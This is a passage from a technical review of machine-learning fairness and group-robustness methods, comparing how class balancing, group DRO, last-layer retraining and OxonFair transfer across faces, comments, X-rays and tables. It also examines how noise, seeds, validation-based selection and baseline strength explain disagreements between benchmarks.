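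The English tweets would make a better test. They include more than 1,000 hateful examples from each gender for setting the cut-offs, and their writers' genders may be hard to infer. Delaney and colleagues reduced the gap there from 5.1 to 3.2 points, but their target was 5, so they had almost nothing to correct. Running OxonFair on these tweets with a stricter target, once with inferred genders and once with true ones, would help separate the two explanations.

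## Does the kind of bias predict transfer better than the kind of data?

CelebA has very few blond men, and Jigsaw has far more harmless comments than toxic ones. A method that corrects one of these problems may do nothing about the other. So when a method works on faces but fails on comments, the reason may be how the datasets are skewed rather than the kind of data they contain. In *Change is Hard*, Yang and colleagues sorted datasets by their kind of bias and tested 20 methods on them.

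### Four kinds of shift

Yang and colleagues study models that meet a different mix of groups in use than they met in training. They describe each input as a combination of core features, which determine the label, and attributes, which needn't have anything to do with it. When the task is to recognize blond hair, the colour of the hair is the core feature and gender is an attribute. Bayes' theorem splits the probability of a label *y* into three factors:

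$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y)$$

The first factor is the evidence from the core features, which is assumed to be the same in training and in use. The second is how much the attribute *a* raises or lowers the probability, and the third is how common the label is overall.

The second factor can have a large effect, as it does in CelebA. According to the counts in Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, 14.9 per cent of the training photographs show blond people. Men make up 41.9 per cent of all the photographs but only 5.7 per cent of the blond ones. Leaving the core features aside, the second factor for blond hair is therefore 5.7/41.9, or about 0.14, for men and 1.62 for women. A model that knew only whether the person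 was a man or a woman could estimate the chance of blond hair as 2 per cent for a man and 24 per cent for a woman.

Kamiran and Calders's reweighing, developed earlier for tables, weights each example by one divided by this simplified second factor. A blond man would get a weight of about 7.3. This removes the link between attribute and label but doesn't change the third factor, the rarity of the label.

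The framework has four basic kinds of shift, and one dataset can have several of them.

| Kind of shift | What is skewed in the training data | How the study measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute goes with a label, but doesn't at test time | Normalized mutual information |
| Attribute imbalance | One attribute is much rarer than another, whatever the label | Normalized entropy of the attribute |
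| Class imbalance | One label is much rarer than another | Normalized entropy of the label |
| Unseen groups | Some groups in the test never occur in training | Yes or no |

Entropy *H* measures how evenly examples are spread over the possible values, and mutual information *I* measures how much the attribute reveals about the label. The two normalized measures are

$$\frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{H(Y)}{\log k}$$

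where *k* is the number of possible labels. The first is 0 when attribute and label are unrelated and 1 when either one determines the other. The second is 1 when all labels are equally common. CelebA scores 0.11 for spurious correlation and 0.61 for the evenness of its labels.

Tables such as Adult don't fit the first category neatly. Men earn more than women in both the training and test rows of Adult, so the link between sex and income still holds at test time. A model that uses this link predicts income more accurately, which is one reason closing the gap on Adult lowers accuracy.

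### Group DRO, resampling and last-layer retraining

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced, replaces the average loss with a weighted sum of the groups' losses and chooses the least favourable weights:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q}\;\sum_{g} q_g\,L_g(\theta),\qquad q_g\ge 0,\;\;\sum_g q_g=1$$

Here *L_g* is the average loss in group *g*. The maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so the model is in effect trained to do as well as possible on its worst group. In practice the weights shift gradually. After each training step, the algorithm multiplies each group's weight by exp(ηL_g) and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.0. With η at 0.1, one step moves the weights to 48 and 52 per cent. After 20 steps with the same losses, the weights are 17 and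 83 per cent.

Undersampling and oversampling can each balance either the classes or the groups, which are combinations of label and attribute. Balancing classes requires only the labels, while balancing CelebA's four groups also requires each person's gender. Undersampling to balance those groups leaves only 1,387 photographs in each, or 5,548 of the original 162,770.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) first trains a network normally, then retrains only its final layer on balanced examples held out from training. The idea is that the network has already learned to detect hair colour and merely relies too much on gender when it combines its features. A similar method, classifier retraining (CRT), also retrains the final layer but uses training examples with balanced classes.

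### What the benchmark found

Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models on 12 datasets. Nine contain images, including three of chest X-rays, and three contain text: the Civil Comments data, pairs of sentences (MultiNLI) and hospital notes (MIMICNotes). For every method and dataset, they tried 16 random settings, then retrained the model with the best settings using three random seeds.

Their main comparison uses no group labels, for training or for choosing the final model, so methods designed to balance groups balance classes instead. The table below compares resampling that balances classes with resampling that had group labels, on the nine datasets with no unseen groups. "Label imbalance" is the difference between the shares of the most and least common labels, in percentage points. The last two columns give worst-group accuracy, in per cent, for plain training and then for resampling,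 with groups defined by attribute and label together.

| Dataset | Input | Label imbalance | Spurious correlation | Classes balanced | Groups balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXRMultisite | X-rays | 97 | 0.13 | 0.0 → 0.1 | 0.0 → 1.1 |
| MIMICNotes | Hospital notes | 81 | 0.00 | 24.2 → 67.1 | 18.7 → 68.0 |
| CheXpert | X-rays | 80 | 0.00 | 41.7 → 74.3 | 50.2 → 75.3 |
| CelebA | Faces | 70 | 0.11 | 57.6 → 74.1 | 62.6 → 87.4 |
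| Civil Comments | Comments | 65 | 0.02 | 63.2 → 61.0 | 63.7 → 73.3 |
| Waterbirds | Birds | 54 | 0.67 | 69.1 → 70.0 | 69.1 → 77.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR | X-rays | 20 | 0.01 | 68.6 → 67.5 | 68.9 → 71.9 |
| MetaShift | Cats and dogs | 13 | 0.13 | 82.1 → 81.0 | 82.6 → 85.6 |
| MultiNLI | Sentence pairs | 0 | 0.04 | 66.4 → 66.8 | 66.8 → 72.3 |

For MIMICNotes and CXRMultisite, these figures come from the benchmark's detailed results. Its summary table lists much higher figures, such as 50.1 per cent for plain training on CXRMultisite. That can't be a worst-group accuracy, because the plain model gave practically every patient the more common label and so got everyone with the other label wrong.

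The best evidence that the kind of bias matters more than the kind of data comes from two sets of chest X-rays, CheXpert from Stanford and MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital. In both, the task is to tell whether a patient has any disease, the groups combine race and gender, and the researchers processed the data in the same way. About 90 per cent of the images in CheXpert have the same label, compared with about 60 per cent in MIMIC-CXR. Balancing the classes raised worst-group accuracy by 32.6 points on CheXpert and lowered it by 1.1 points on MIMIC-CXR. The form of the input can't explain that difference, though the two hospitals may differ in other ways, such as how reliable their labels are.

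Gains were also large on hospital notes, X-rays and faces. These inputs are quite different, but all three datasets have a rare label. MIMICNotes, the hospital-notes dataset, is the closest in the benchmark to a table because the researchers turned each patient's notes into 5,000 word-frequency scores and used a small network, though it is still very different from a census record with 14 columns.

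### What balancing classes changes

Much of the gain on CheXpert and MIMICNotes seems to come from a shift in the cut-off. AUC barely changed, going from 85.4 to 86.3 per cent on CheXpert and from 85.2 to 85.1 on MIMICNotes, so the balanced models rank patients about as well as before. But they assign the rare label more often. Because the groups are defined partly by label, the worst group is often one with the rare label, so its accuracy rises. Overall accuracy fell from 88.6 to 79.6 per cent on CheXpert and from 91.1 to 81.4 on MIMICNotes.

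One lower cut-off for everyone might achieve much the same thing. That may be worth doing if missing the rare label is a serious error, but it wouldn't necessarily make the model treat men and women more equally. The benchmark reports worst-group accuracy and nine other performance measures, none of which is a gap between social groups. So its results don't show that the kind of bias predicts whether a method will narrow an equal opportunity or demographic parity gap.

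In CXRMultisite, a spurious correlation accompanies a rare label. The dataset combines X-rays from two hospitals so that 90 per cent of the patients with pneumonia come from Boston and 90 per cent of the healthy ones from Stanford. After class balancing, accuracy averaged over the two labels rose from 50 to 88 per cent, but worst-group accuracy stayed near zero. The model probably classified the X-rays by hospital rather than by signs of disease. Even with group labels, the best of the 20 methods reached only 27.8 per cent accuracy on the worst group.

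Civil Comments is another exception. Its labels are almost as unbalanced as CelebA's, yet class balancing lowered worst-group accuracy by 2.2 points. Gentler versions did better than plain training, which reached 63.2 per cent. Weighting the classes by the square root of the usual weights reached 68.6 per cent, and CRT, which rebalances only the final layer, reached 67.8. So a rare label is a reason to try balancing, but it doesn't determine which version will work.

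Yang and colleagues also tested whether balancing matters more for a network's features or for its final classifier. They trained each part with or without balancing and averaged the results over datasets with the same dominant kind of shift. The figures are changes in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, relative to plain training.

| Dominant shift | Features balanced | Classifier balanced |
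|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Unseen groups | −0.4 | −0.4 |

They conclude that ordinary training produces good enough features to handle spurious correlation and class imbalance, but that attribute imbalance needs better features. The claim about spurious correlation and class imbalance has much more support, since a gain of 1.1 points is small.

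Their claim that existing methods make little progress on attribute imbalance depends heavily on the group labels being missing. If a dataset has few photographs of older women, balancing the class labels will leave older women just as rare. With group labels, resampling raised worst-group accuracy on all nine datasets in the table, including by 9.6 points on Civil Comments and 5.5 on MultiNLI. The researchers chose each method's settings for this comparison by worst-group accuracy on the test data, so the gains are probably overstated. Still, these results suggest that a method needs to correct the particular imbalance in the data, and whether it can depends on the available labels as well as the kind of bias.

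### Can the two explanations be separated?

The benchmark can only partly separate the kind of bias from the kind of data. All four datasets that Yang and colleagues mark as having a spurious correlation contain images, and so do all three with unseen groups. The average gain of 8.1 points under spurious correlation is therefore not evidence about text. Only attribute imbalance and class imbalance occur in both images and text, and the benchmark has no tables of personal records.

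Sorting the datasets also involves some judgement. In MultiNLI, a model has to decide whether the second sentence of a pair contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Of the pairs whose second sentence contains a negation such as "no" or "never", 76 per cent are contradictions, compared with 30 per cent of the other pairs. Idrissi and colleagues treat this as a spurious correlation, but Yang and colleagues mark the dataset as having only attribute imbalance. Its normalized mutual information is only 0.04, mainly because just 7 per cent of the pairs contain such a negation. Yang and colleagues also report Cramér's V, which is 0.25 for MultiNLI and 0.31 for CelebA, so the two datasets look much more alike on that measure.

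Yang and colleagues assign each dataset to its dominant shift before averaging, but Tan and colleagues declined to name a source of bias for each of their seven image datasets because each often reflects several at once. The table above supports their caution. Waterbirds has by far the strongest spurious correlation but gained less than a point from class balancing, while CelebA, with a much weaker correlation and a rarer label, gained 16.5 points.

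### Where balancing helps and where it backfires

Idrissi and colleagues compared several forms of balancing on two image and two text datasets. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method, ran each combination five times, and used group labels to choose the final model. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
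| Plain training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Classes oversampled | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Classes undersampled | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 |
| Groups oversampled | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Groups undersampled | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

Group balancing beat plain training on all four datasets, so its benefit carries over between images and text here. Most of the gains on images are only a little larger than the variation between runs. The clearest gain, more than 10 points, is on Civil Comments.

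The ranking of methods transfers less well. Group DRO was about level with group balancing on three datasets but 8.4 points ahead of every other method on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic when the correlation affects so few examples. MultiNLI's smallest group has 1,521 pairs, so undersampling all six groups to that size keeps less than 5 per cent of the data. Group DRO can adjust the weights more gradually. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, group DRO also did best on MultiNLI when group labels were available, with 76.0 per cent on the worst group against 72.3 for resampling. This supports the pattern but not necessarily the explanation.

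A simulation by Idrissi and colleagues shows why models do worse on rare groups. Each example had one core feature, one spurious feature that was easier to learn, and 1,200 noise features. With plain training, the model used the spurious feature to classify the majority and memorized the rest by their noise features, which didn't help with new examples. After the researchers undersampled the larger groups, the spurious feature no longer predicted the label and the model used the core feature. Oversampling also worked, but only if they stopped training at the right time.

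LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found the same problem on real data. They trained image and language models for much longer than usual, about three times as long on CelebA, and balanced only the classes. On both CelebA and Civil Comments, oversampling the rarer class or giving it more weight in the loss worked at first, but worst-group accuracy then collapsed to about the level of plain training or below. They believe the models saw each example from the smallest group in the rarer class, such as blond men, so often that they overfitted that group.

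Undersampling avoids that repetition but can also do harm. On Waterbirds, where the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds, the training data contains 1,113 waterbirds and 3,682 landbirds, only 184 of which appear against water. Cutting the landbirds to 1,113 leaves about 56 of those 184, and worst-group accuracy fell. On CelebA, the small group is blond men, who are in the smaller class. Undersampling the people who aren't blond keeps all 1,387 blond men and raises their share of the photographs from 0.9 to 2.9 per cent, and worst-group accuracy rose. LaBonte and colleagues conclude that undersampling classes is risky when the larger class contains a small group.

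This rule, which concerns how the groups are arranged, correctly separates two image datasets but does less well on Civil Comments. When researchers divide that data by toxicity and by whether a comment mentions any identity, the larger class, harmless comments, has no small group, since 90,337 of its 238,523 comments mention an identity. The rule therefore gives no reason to expect harm from undersampling the classes, yet Idrissi and colleagues found that doing so cut worst-group accuracy from 61.3 to 51.2 per cent. They suggest that undersampling may discard most of the worst group by chance, but that is hard to reconcile with groups of this size.

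As a compromise, LaBonte and colleagues propose discarding part of the larger class and then oversampling the smaller class in the remaining data. This beat the other forms of class balancing on Waterbirds, where the best ratio after discarding was 2 to 1, and on Civil Comments, where it was 3 to 1. On CelebA, full undersampling remained best. Partial balancing therefore did well on Civil Comments in two separate studies, so it is a reasonable first choice for that dataset.

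Even the same method can have opposite effects on the same comments. Oversampling the toxic class raised worst-group accuracy by 6.2 points for Idrissi and colleagues, while balancing the classes lowered it by 2.2 points for Yang and colleagues. Idrissi and colleagues used four groups and had group labels for choosing the model, whereas Yang and colleagues used 16 groups and had no such labels.

### Explanations that apply to both images and text

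*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data can help a simple linear classifier when the data has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. The classifier draws its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, so a few extreme examples determine where it goes. A larger group is more likely to contain such examples and can push the boundary towards a smaller group. Making the groups equal in size removes this advantage. The argument depends only on how the data is distributed, so it would apply equally to pixels, words or columns, but a proof about a linear model may not hold for a whole neural network.

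LaBonte and colleagues looked for a shared cause inside the networks. For each group, they measured how much the network's final features vary along the direction in which they vary most, a quantity called λ₁. They then compared the smaller and larger groups with the same label:

$$\rho=\frac{\lambda_1(\text{smaller group})}{\lambda_1(\text{larger group})}$$

The ratio was at least 1 for every label on CelebA, Waterbirds, Civil Comments and MultiNLI, except in one run on CelebA. The features of smaller groups are therefore more spread out, even after class balancing, which may make these groups harder to classify. The label with the largest ratio usually also had the largest difference in accuracy between groups. The pattern holds for images and text, but these results don't show that reducing the ratio would make a model more accurate for the smaller group.

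LaBonte and colleagues tested models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters and found that larger ones generally did better on the worst group, provided the classes were suitably balanced. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, larger models did no better or even worse, and the decline was most severe on Civil Comments. Once models were large enough to fit their training data perfectly, increasing their size further helped on the two image datasets but slightly hurt on the comments. Class balancing did not remove this difference between images and text, and the researchers don't know what causes it.

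### Waterbirds as a stand-in for social groups

Many fairness studies use Waterbirds, although it contains no people. Its creators cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds, which let them control how often each kind of bird appears on land or water. Tan and colleagues included it in their benchmark because earlier work had used it, but they warn that such datasets may be too simple to reflect how difficult fairness really is.

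Several results support the warning. In their benchmark of seven datasets, gap regularization lowered accuracy or AUC on every dataset except Waterbirds. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, DFR used without group labels raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 69.1 to 89.0 per cent, but lowered it from 68.6 to 67.1 per cent on MIMIC-CXR, where the groups are defined by race and gender.

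Part of the reason is that the spurious correlation in Waterbirds is so strong. It scores 0.67, five times as high as any other dataset in that benchmark, so a method has an unusually clear shortcut to remove. The shortcut is also easy to separate from the answer, because changing the background doesn't change the bird. A person's apparent gender, by contrast, comes from the same face and hair that the model has to judge. And because the backgrounds have no real connection to the labels, removing their influence need not reduce accuracy on a balanced test, whereas with income or disease, some of the difference between groups may be real.

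Waterbirds also contains some wrong labels, as LaBonte and colleagues acknowledge, and its results depend heavily on the baseline. Idrissi and colleagues' plain model was 85.5 per cent accurate on the worst group, compared with 69.1 per cent for Yang and colleagues' plain model. A method that merely matched the stronger baseline would seem to have gained more than 16 percentage points if it were compared with the weaker one. Success on Waterbirds is reasonable evidence that a method can remove a strong, artificial shortcut, but much weaker evidence that it will help a social group.

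### Keeping the task the same

A more direct test would keep the people, labels and groups the same and change only the form of the input. None of the comparisons described so far does this. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR are nearly the reverse, because they share a task and kind of input but have different label balances. MIMICNotes and MIMIC-CXR both contain hospital data, but MIMICNotes is used to predict whether a patient will die and MIMIC-CXR to detect disease, so a difference in results could come from either the task or the input.

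Hospitals would be a good place to run the missing experiment, because they often hold test results in tables, written notes and scans for the same patients. Researchers could predict the same outcome from each and apply the same fairness method every time. The outcome would then be equally rare, and equally linked to race or sex, for all three inputs, so any difference in how well the method worked would have to come from the input or the model suited to it. To separate those two, the researchers would also need to vary the size of each model and measure how easily it could infer the patient's group. Simulated job applications, such as those in the FairCVtest dataset, would allow more control, because their designers can set how strongly the scores favour one group.

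## How much of the disagreement comes from noise, tuning and choice of metric?

Noise is large enough to explain many of the small disagreements between studies, especially on comments and small tables, but it can't explain the largest ones. For example, OxonFair nearly closed the gap on faces in its own paper but widened it by almost four points in the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, who had given the toolkit different goals. Weak baselines and different ways of choosing the final model account for other disagreements.

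### Small gaps and small groups

Han and colleagues trained plain models ten times on each dataset, with a new random split and a new seed each time. The table gives the average gap and its standard deviation over the ten runs, in points. "Runs" is the number of times each method would have to be run to show reliably that it halves the gap.

| Data and groups | Examples | Demographic parity gap | Runs | Equal opportunity gap | Runs |
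|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA "attractive", gender | 202,599 | 52.39 ± 1.27 | 1 | 35.53 ± 1.82 | 1 |
| Adult, gender | 45,222 | 16.67 ± 0.69 | 1 | 7.93 ± 2.88 | 9 |
| COMPAS, race | 6,172 | 16.83 ± 3.48 | 3 | 20.05 ± 3.95 | 3 |
| Bank marketing, age | 41,188 | 10.88 ± 4.27 | 10 | 6.16 ± 4.90 | 40 |
| Jigsaw, gender | – | 8.17 ± 3.35 | 11 | 4.90 ± 3.94 | 41 |
| German Credit, gender | 1,000 | 7.36 ± 4.35 | 22 | 2.74 ± 1.76 | 26 |
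| Census change of address, gender | 80,329 | 0.18 ± 0.17 | 56 | 0.08 ± 0.09 | 80 |

Noise depends more on how large the gap and the groups are than on the kind of data. Adult and German Credit are both tables, but the gap is very stable on Adult and less stable on German Credit than on the Jigsaw comments. The bank data has 41,188 rows, but one age group is about 38 times as large as the other, so the smaller group has fewer than 1,100 people.

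The number of runs comes from a standard formula. To detect a difference of δ between two methods whose results have a standard deviation of σ, each method needs about

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs. If the results follow a normal distribution, the two constants give a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. On Jigsaw, half of the demographic parity gap is 4.1 points and σ is 3.35, so *n* comes to about 10.5, or 11 runs. The formula is only a rough guide. It assumes that both methods vary equally, and a single run would never be enough to find out how much a method varies. If both methods use the same splits, some of the luck cancels out and fewer runs will do.

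Many studies do three or five runs. With five, a comparison can reliably detect only differences of about 1.8 standard deviations or more. On Jigsaw that is 6 points, so a method would have to remove nearly three-quarters of the 8-point gap for five runs to detect the improvement reliably.

Equal opportunity is usually noisier than demographic parity because it uses only people whose true label is positive. In Adult, about 11 per cent of women, or roughly 1,600, have a high income. A test set containing a fifth of the rows would include about 320 of them. Random variation in which women are included would then give the equal opportunity gap a standard deviation of about 3 points, close to the 2.9 that Han and colleagues observed.

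The same calculation works for any dataset. A true positive rate *p* estimated from *m* positive examples has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{m}}$$

A rate of 70 per cent measured on 50 positives has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, and the gap between two groups of that size has a standard error of 9.2 points. Reducing the standard error of a single rate to one point takes 2,100 positives. The full Jigsaw dataset has only about 530 toxic comments that mention transgender people, so a test on all of them would still have a standard error of 2 points.

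Small samples also make the average gap look larger than it is. Papers report the gap without its sign, so a model that favours women by 5 points in one run and men by 5 points in the next has an average gap of 5, not zero. On German Credit, a test set of 200 people would include about 62 from the smaller gender group. A model that treated both genders equally and approved three-quarters of applicants would still show an average demographic parity gap of about 5 points. The measured gap was 7.4 points, so much of it may come from the small sample, and a fairness method can't remove that part.

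Readers can spot this problem in a published table by dividing the average gap by its standard deviation. If the true gap is zero and the errors follow a normal distribution, the ratio is about 1.3. The ratio is 1.1 for change of address and 1.7 for German Credit, compared with 2.4 for Jigsaw and 24 for Adult.

Han and colleagues marked 7 of their 19 combinations of table and sensitive attribute as unsuitable for testing fairness because the gap was too small. They marked none of the image or text combinations this way.

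Whether a dataset is suitable also depends on the measure. One of the seven is the census employment task with gender. Plain training left gaps of only 0.6 points in demographic parity and 0.9 in equal opportunity, but the equalized odds gap was 10.8 points, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The model must therefore have wrongly predicted a job for one gender about 10 points more often than for the other. This task is one of the most stable tests in the benchmark for someone who cares about false positives.

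### Random seeds

Han and colleagues changed the split and the seed together, so their results don't show how much each contributes. Baldini and colleagues changed only the seed, which moved the gap on Jigsaw by up to 5 points. Yang and colleagues also kept the test data fixed in their benchmark of 12 image and text datasets, and reran each tuned model with three seeds.

The seed mattered much more on some datasets than on others. With plain training, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy was 4.7 points on Waterbirds, whose smallest training group has 56 pictures. It was 3.4 points on the CheXpert X-rays (506 images in the smallest group) and 0.2 points on the MIMIC-CXR X-rays (7,846). A likely reason is that when a model sees few examples of a group, their order and the starting weights strongly influence what it learns. Group size doesn't fully explain the differences, since the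 standard deviation was 2.3 points on MultiNLI, whose smallest group has 1,521 sentence pairs, but only 0.8 points on MetaShift, whose smallest has 196 pictures.

In Yang and colleagues' results, balancing the classes by resampling raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 0.9 points, but the standard error of that difference is almost 3 points, so the gain is indistinguishable from noise. The fall of 1.1 points on MIMIC-CXR is small but about five times its standard error. On Civil Comments, the fall of 2.2 points is nearly three times its standard error, which suggests a real effect, but three seeds are too few to make this strong evidence.

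In Tan and colleagues' benchmark, gap regularization's results on CelebA varied about ten times as much as those of plain training. Its average improvement is still fairly reliable, because the 12-point cut in the equalized odds gap is more than four times its standard error.

More seeds can't make up for a small test set. In the comparison by race that Delaney and colleagues ran on Jigsaw, a hundred new seeds would average out the randomness in training, but every model would still be tested on the same 25 toxic comments about Asian people.

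### Choosing a model on validation data

Anyone who tunes a fairness method has to decide which of the resulting models to keep. Tan and colleagues chose in two stages, using each group's accuracy on validation data.

They first chose a plain model as the baseline. They found the highest accuracy any plain model reached for each group, then picked the model whose two accuracies were closest to that pair. Suppose three plain models have accuracies of 83 and 91, 84 and 90, and 82 and 92 per cent, with the worse-served group first. The highest accuracies are 84 and 92. The first model becomes the baseline because it is 1.4 points from that pair, while the others are 2 points away.

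The second stage sorts the models from each fairness method by comparing them with this baseline.

| Category | Worse-served group's accuracy | Better-served group's accuracy | Model they keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Higher | Higher | Smallest accuracy gap |
| Sub-optimal | Higher | Lower | Smallest accuracy gap |
| Degradation | Lower | Lower | Closest to the baseline |
| Unwanted | Lower | Higher | None |

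They work down the table and stop at the first category that contains a model. This protects both groups from harm, but it doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. If one model reaches 83.5 and 92 per cent accuracy on the two groups and another reaches 85 and 89, the rule keeps the first because both groups gained. The chosen model's accuracy gap is 8.5 points, wider than the baseline's 8, while the rejected model's is 4. Random augmentation could therefore be "optimal" on all seven datasets even though its accuracy gap was wider than plain training's on five.

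Tan and colleagues then checked whether each method stayed in the same category on the test data as on the validation data. Random augmentation did so on all seven datasets. The other twelve methods did so on two to five datasets each, or about half the time overall. In 13 of 83 cases, the chosen model fell into the "unwanted" category on the test data, although the selection rule excludes models in that category on the validation data.

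DFR had the most striking reversal. It was "optimal" on all seven validation sets but on only two test sets. DFR retrains a network's last layer on held-out examples, and if these came from the validation set, its validation results would be inflated.

Searching through many settings makes this kind of disappointment more likely. Among 100 equally good models, the one with the best validation score will on average look about 2.5 standard errors better than it is, if their errors are independent. With UTKFace's roughly 2,400 validation images, an accuracy of 93 per cent has a standard error of half a point, so the top-scoring model could look more than a point better than it is. The real effect is smaller because similar models tend to fail on the same images, but random augmentation's gain on UTKFace was only 0.4 points.

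The rule for selecting a version of a model can matter as much as the choice of method. On the HAM10000 skin images, Tan and colleagues compared two versions of GroupDRO. The version they selected with their two-stage rule had an equalized odds gap of 9.1 points, while the one they selected for overall performance had a gap of 13.9. On Waterbirds, however, the version selected for overall accuracy had the smaller gap, 28.1 points instead of 32.7, and was also more accurate.

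### Strong and weak baselines

A fairness method looks better when it is compared with a weak baseline model. Han and colleagues collected the accuracies that five earlier papers reported on the Adult dataset, which range from about 68 to 85 per cent. They attribute the spread to differences in how researchers prepared and split the data. Two of the five figures are below the 75 per cent that a model could reach by predicting a low income for everyone.

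Baselines differ on faces too. In predicting wavy hair on CelebA, plain training was 82.5 per cent accurate in Han and colleagues' benchmark and 86.6 per cent in Tan and colleagues'. The first team shrank the photographs to 48 by 48 pixels, while the second used 224 by 224, started from a pretrained network and tuned it extensively. Tan and colleagues' gap regularization model was 85.6 per cent accurate, a point below its own baseline, with a demographic parity gap of 24 points. It would seem to improve both accuracy and fairness if it were compared instead with Han and colleagues' plain model, which had a gap of 34 points.

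For plain training, the two benchmarks report nearly the same demographic parity gap, at 34 and 33 points. Their equalized odds gaps are 52.7 and 18.1 points, but much of that difference comes from how they combine the gaps for the two labels. Tan and colleagues average them, while Han and colleagues' figures imply that they add them. Halving the larger number gives 26.4, which leaves a difference of about 8 points.

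Even a carefully tuned baseline may not be the best one. Tan and colleagues searched over two optimizers, Adam and SGD, and fixed the batch size at 256 and the network at ResNet-18. They tried other choices in separate experiments with plain training, and the table shows the results on Waterbirds.

| Method on Waterbirds | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training, main comparison | 85.6 | 33.5 |
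| Plain, Adagrad optimizer | 87.8 | 26.0 |
| Plain, batch size 128 | 88.1 | 24.3 |
| Plain, ResNet-50 | 90.3 | 19.5 |
| Random augmentation | 86.1 | 31.0 |
| MCDP | 86.0 | 27.0 |
| GroupDRO | 85.5 | 32.7 |

With only a change of batch size or optimizer, plain training beat six of the thirteen methods on both measures, including the three shown here. On the skin dataset Fitzpatrick17k, plain training with Adagrad slightly outperformed random augmentation, with an AUC of 91.4 against 91.3 and an equalized odds gap of 3.9 points against 4.4. These comparisons somewhat favor plain training, because they use its best results, chosen after the fact, and the fairness methods might have gained from the same changes. On CelebA, neither batch size nor network size made much difference.

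Tan and colleagues advise spending most of a tuning budget on the optimizer and its learning rate. In 23 of 35 combinations of dataset and measure, results varied more with the optimizer than with batch size or network size. Some of that variation is noise. On HAM10000, the average equalized odds score differed by about 4 points between the best and worst optimizers, but each optimizer's scores had a standard deviation of 2 to 6 points between runs.

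### A stopping rule that carries over

Few benchmarks test whether a way of tuning works on several kinds of data. Yang and colleagues tested rules for when to stop training, assuming that nobody has recorded the groups. Each rule stopped training where a particular measure was best on validation data. They compared the worst-group accuracy at that point with the highest reached at any point in training. The table shows how many percentage points of worst-group test accuracy each rule lost, averaged over many methods.

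| Stop at the best | CelebA | Civil Comments | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | Hospital notes | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the worst label | 5.0 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Balanced accuracy | 4.4 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| AUC | 12.2 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 6.6 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| Overall accuracy | 18.6 | 13.7 | 30.9 | 5.1 | 19.9 | 1.9 |

Stopping training when accuracy on the worst label peaked lost 1.8 points on average, compared with 15 points when stopping on overall accuracy. This rule was the best or close to the best on faces, comments, X-rays and hospital notes. This is some of the clearest evidence that a tuning rule can transfer, though the benchmark has no tables of personal records.

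The rule works because the worst group often has the rare label. It uses no group information, so it can't distinguish a model that fails on blond men from one that fails equally on all blond people. A team that wants a small gap between men and women would still have to measure that gap, which is unreliable on small validation sets, as Wang and colleagues found for comments.

### Why OxonFair succeeded in one paper and failed in another

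Both teams used OxonFair on CelebA with gender as the sensitive attribute, but almost everything else differed.

| | OxonFair's own paper | Tan and colleagues' benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-50, all attributes at once | ResNet-18, wavy hair only |
| Goal set for the toolkit | Highest accuracy with an equal opportunity gap of at most 1 point | Five goals, none using equal opportunity |
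| Choice of final model | By that goal | By each group's accuracy |
| Gap reported | Equal opportunity, average of six attributes including wavy hair | Equalized odds, wavy hair |
| Plain training → OxonFair | 21.9 → 2.4 | 18.1 → 21.9 |

Two of OxonFair's five goals in the benchmark were to minimize a standard fairness gap, equalized odds in one and demographic parity in the other, without reducing overall accuracy. The other three concerned only accuracy, such as raising the worse-served group's accuracy. Tan and colleagues then chose among the results with their two-stage rule, which ignores equalized odds.

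That rule works against per-group thresholds. Each group has a cut-off that gives it the highest accuracy, and plain training usually ends up near it. To equalize true positive rates, OxonFair has to move at least one group's cut-off away from that point, which normally lowers the group's accuracy. The rule then rejects the model or keeps the version that differs least from plain training. OxonFair's final model on CelebA was almost identical to the baseline in accuracy, at 86.5 per cent overall and 83.6 per cent for the worse-served group.

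The difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds probably explains less of the disagreement. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that a single cut-off per group works poorly for equalized odds because it can't control both error rates. But a plain model predicts wavy hair much less often for men, so lowering the men's cut-off should at first narrow the gap in both error rates. Running the benchmark's network with the goal from OxonFair's own paper and reporting both measures would test this directly.

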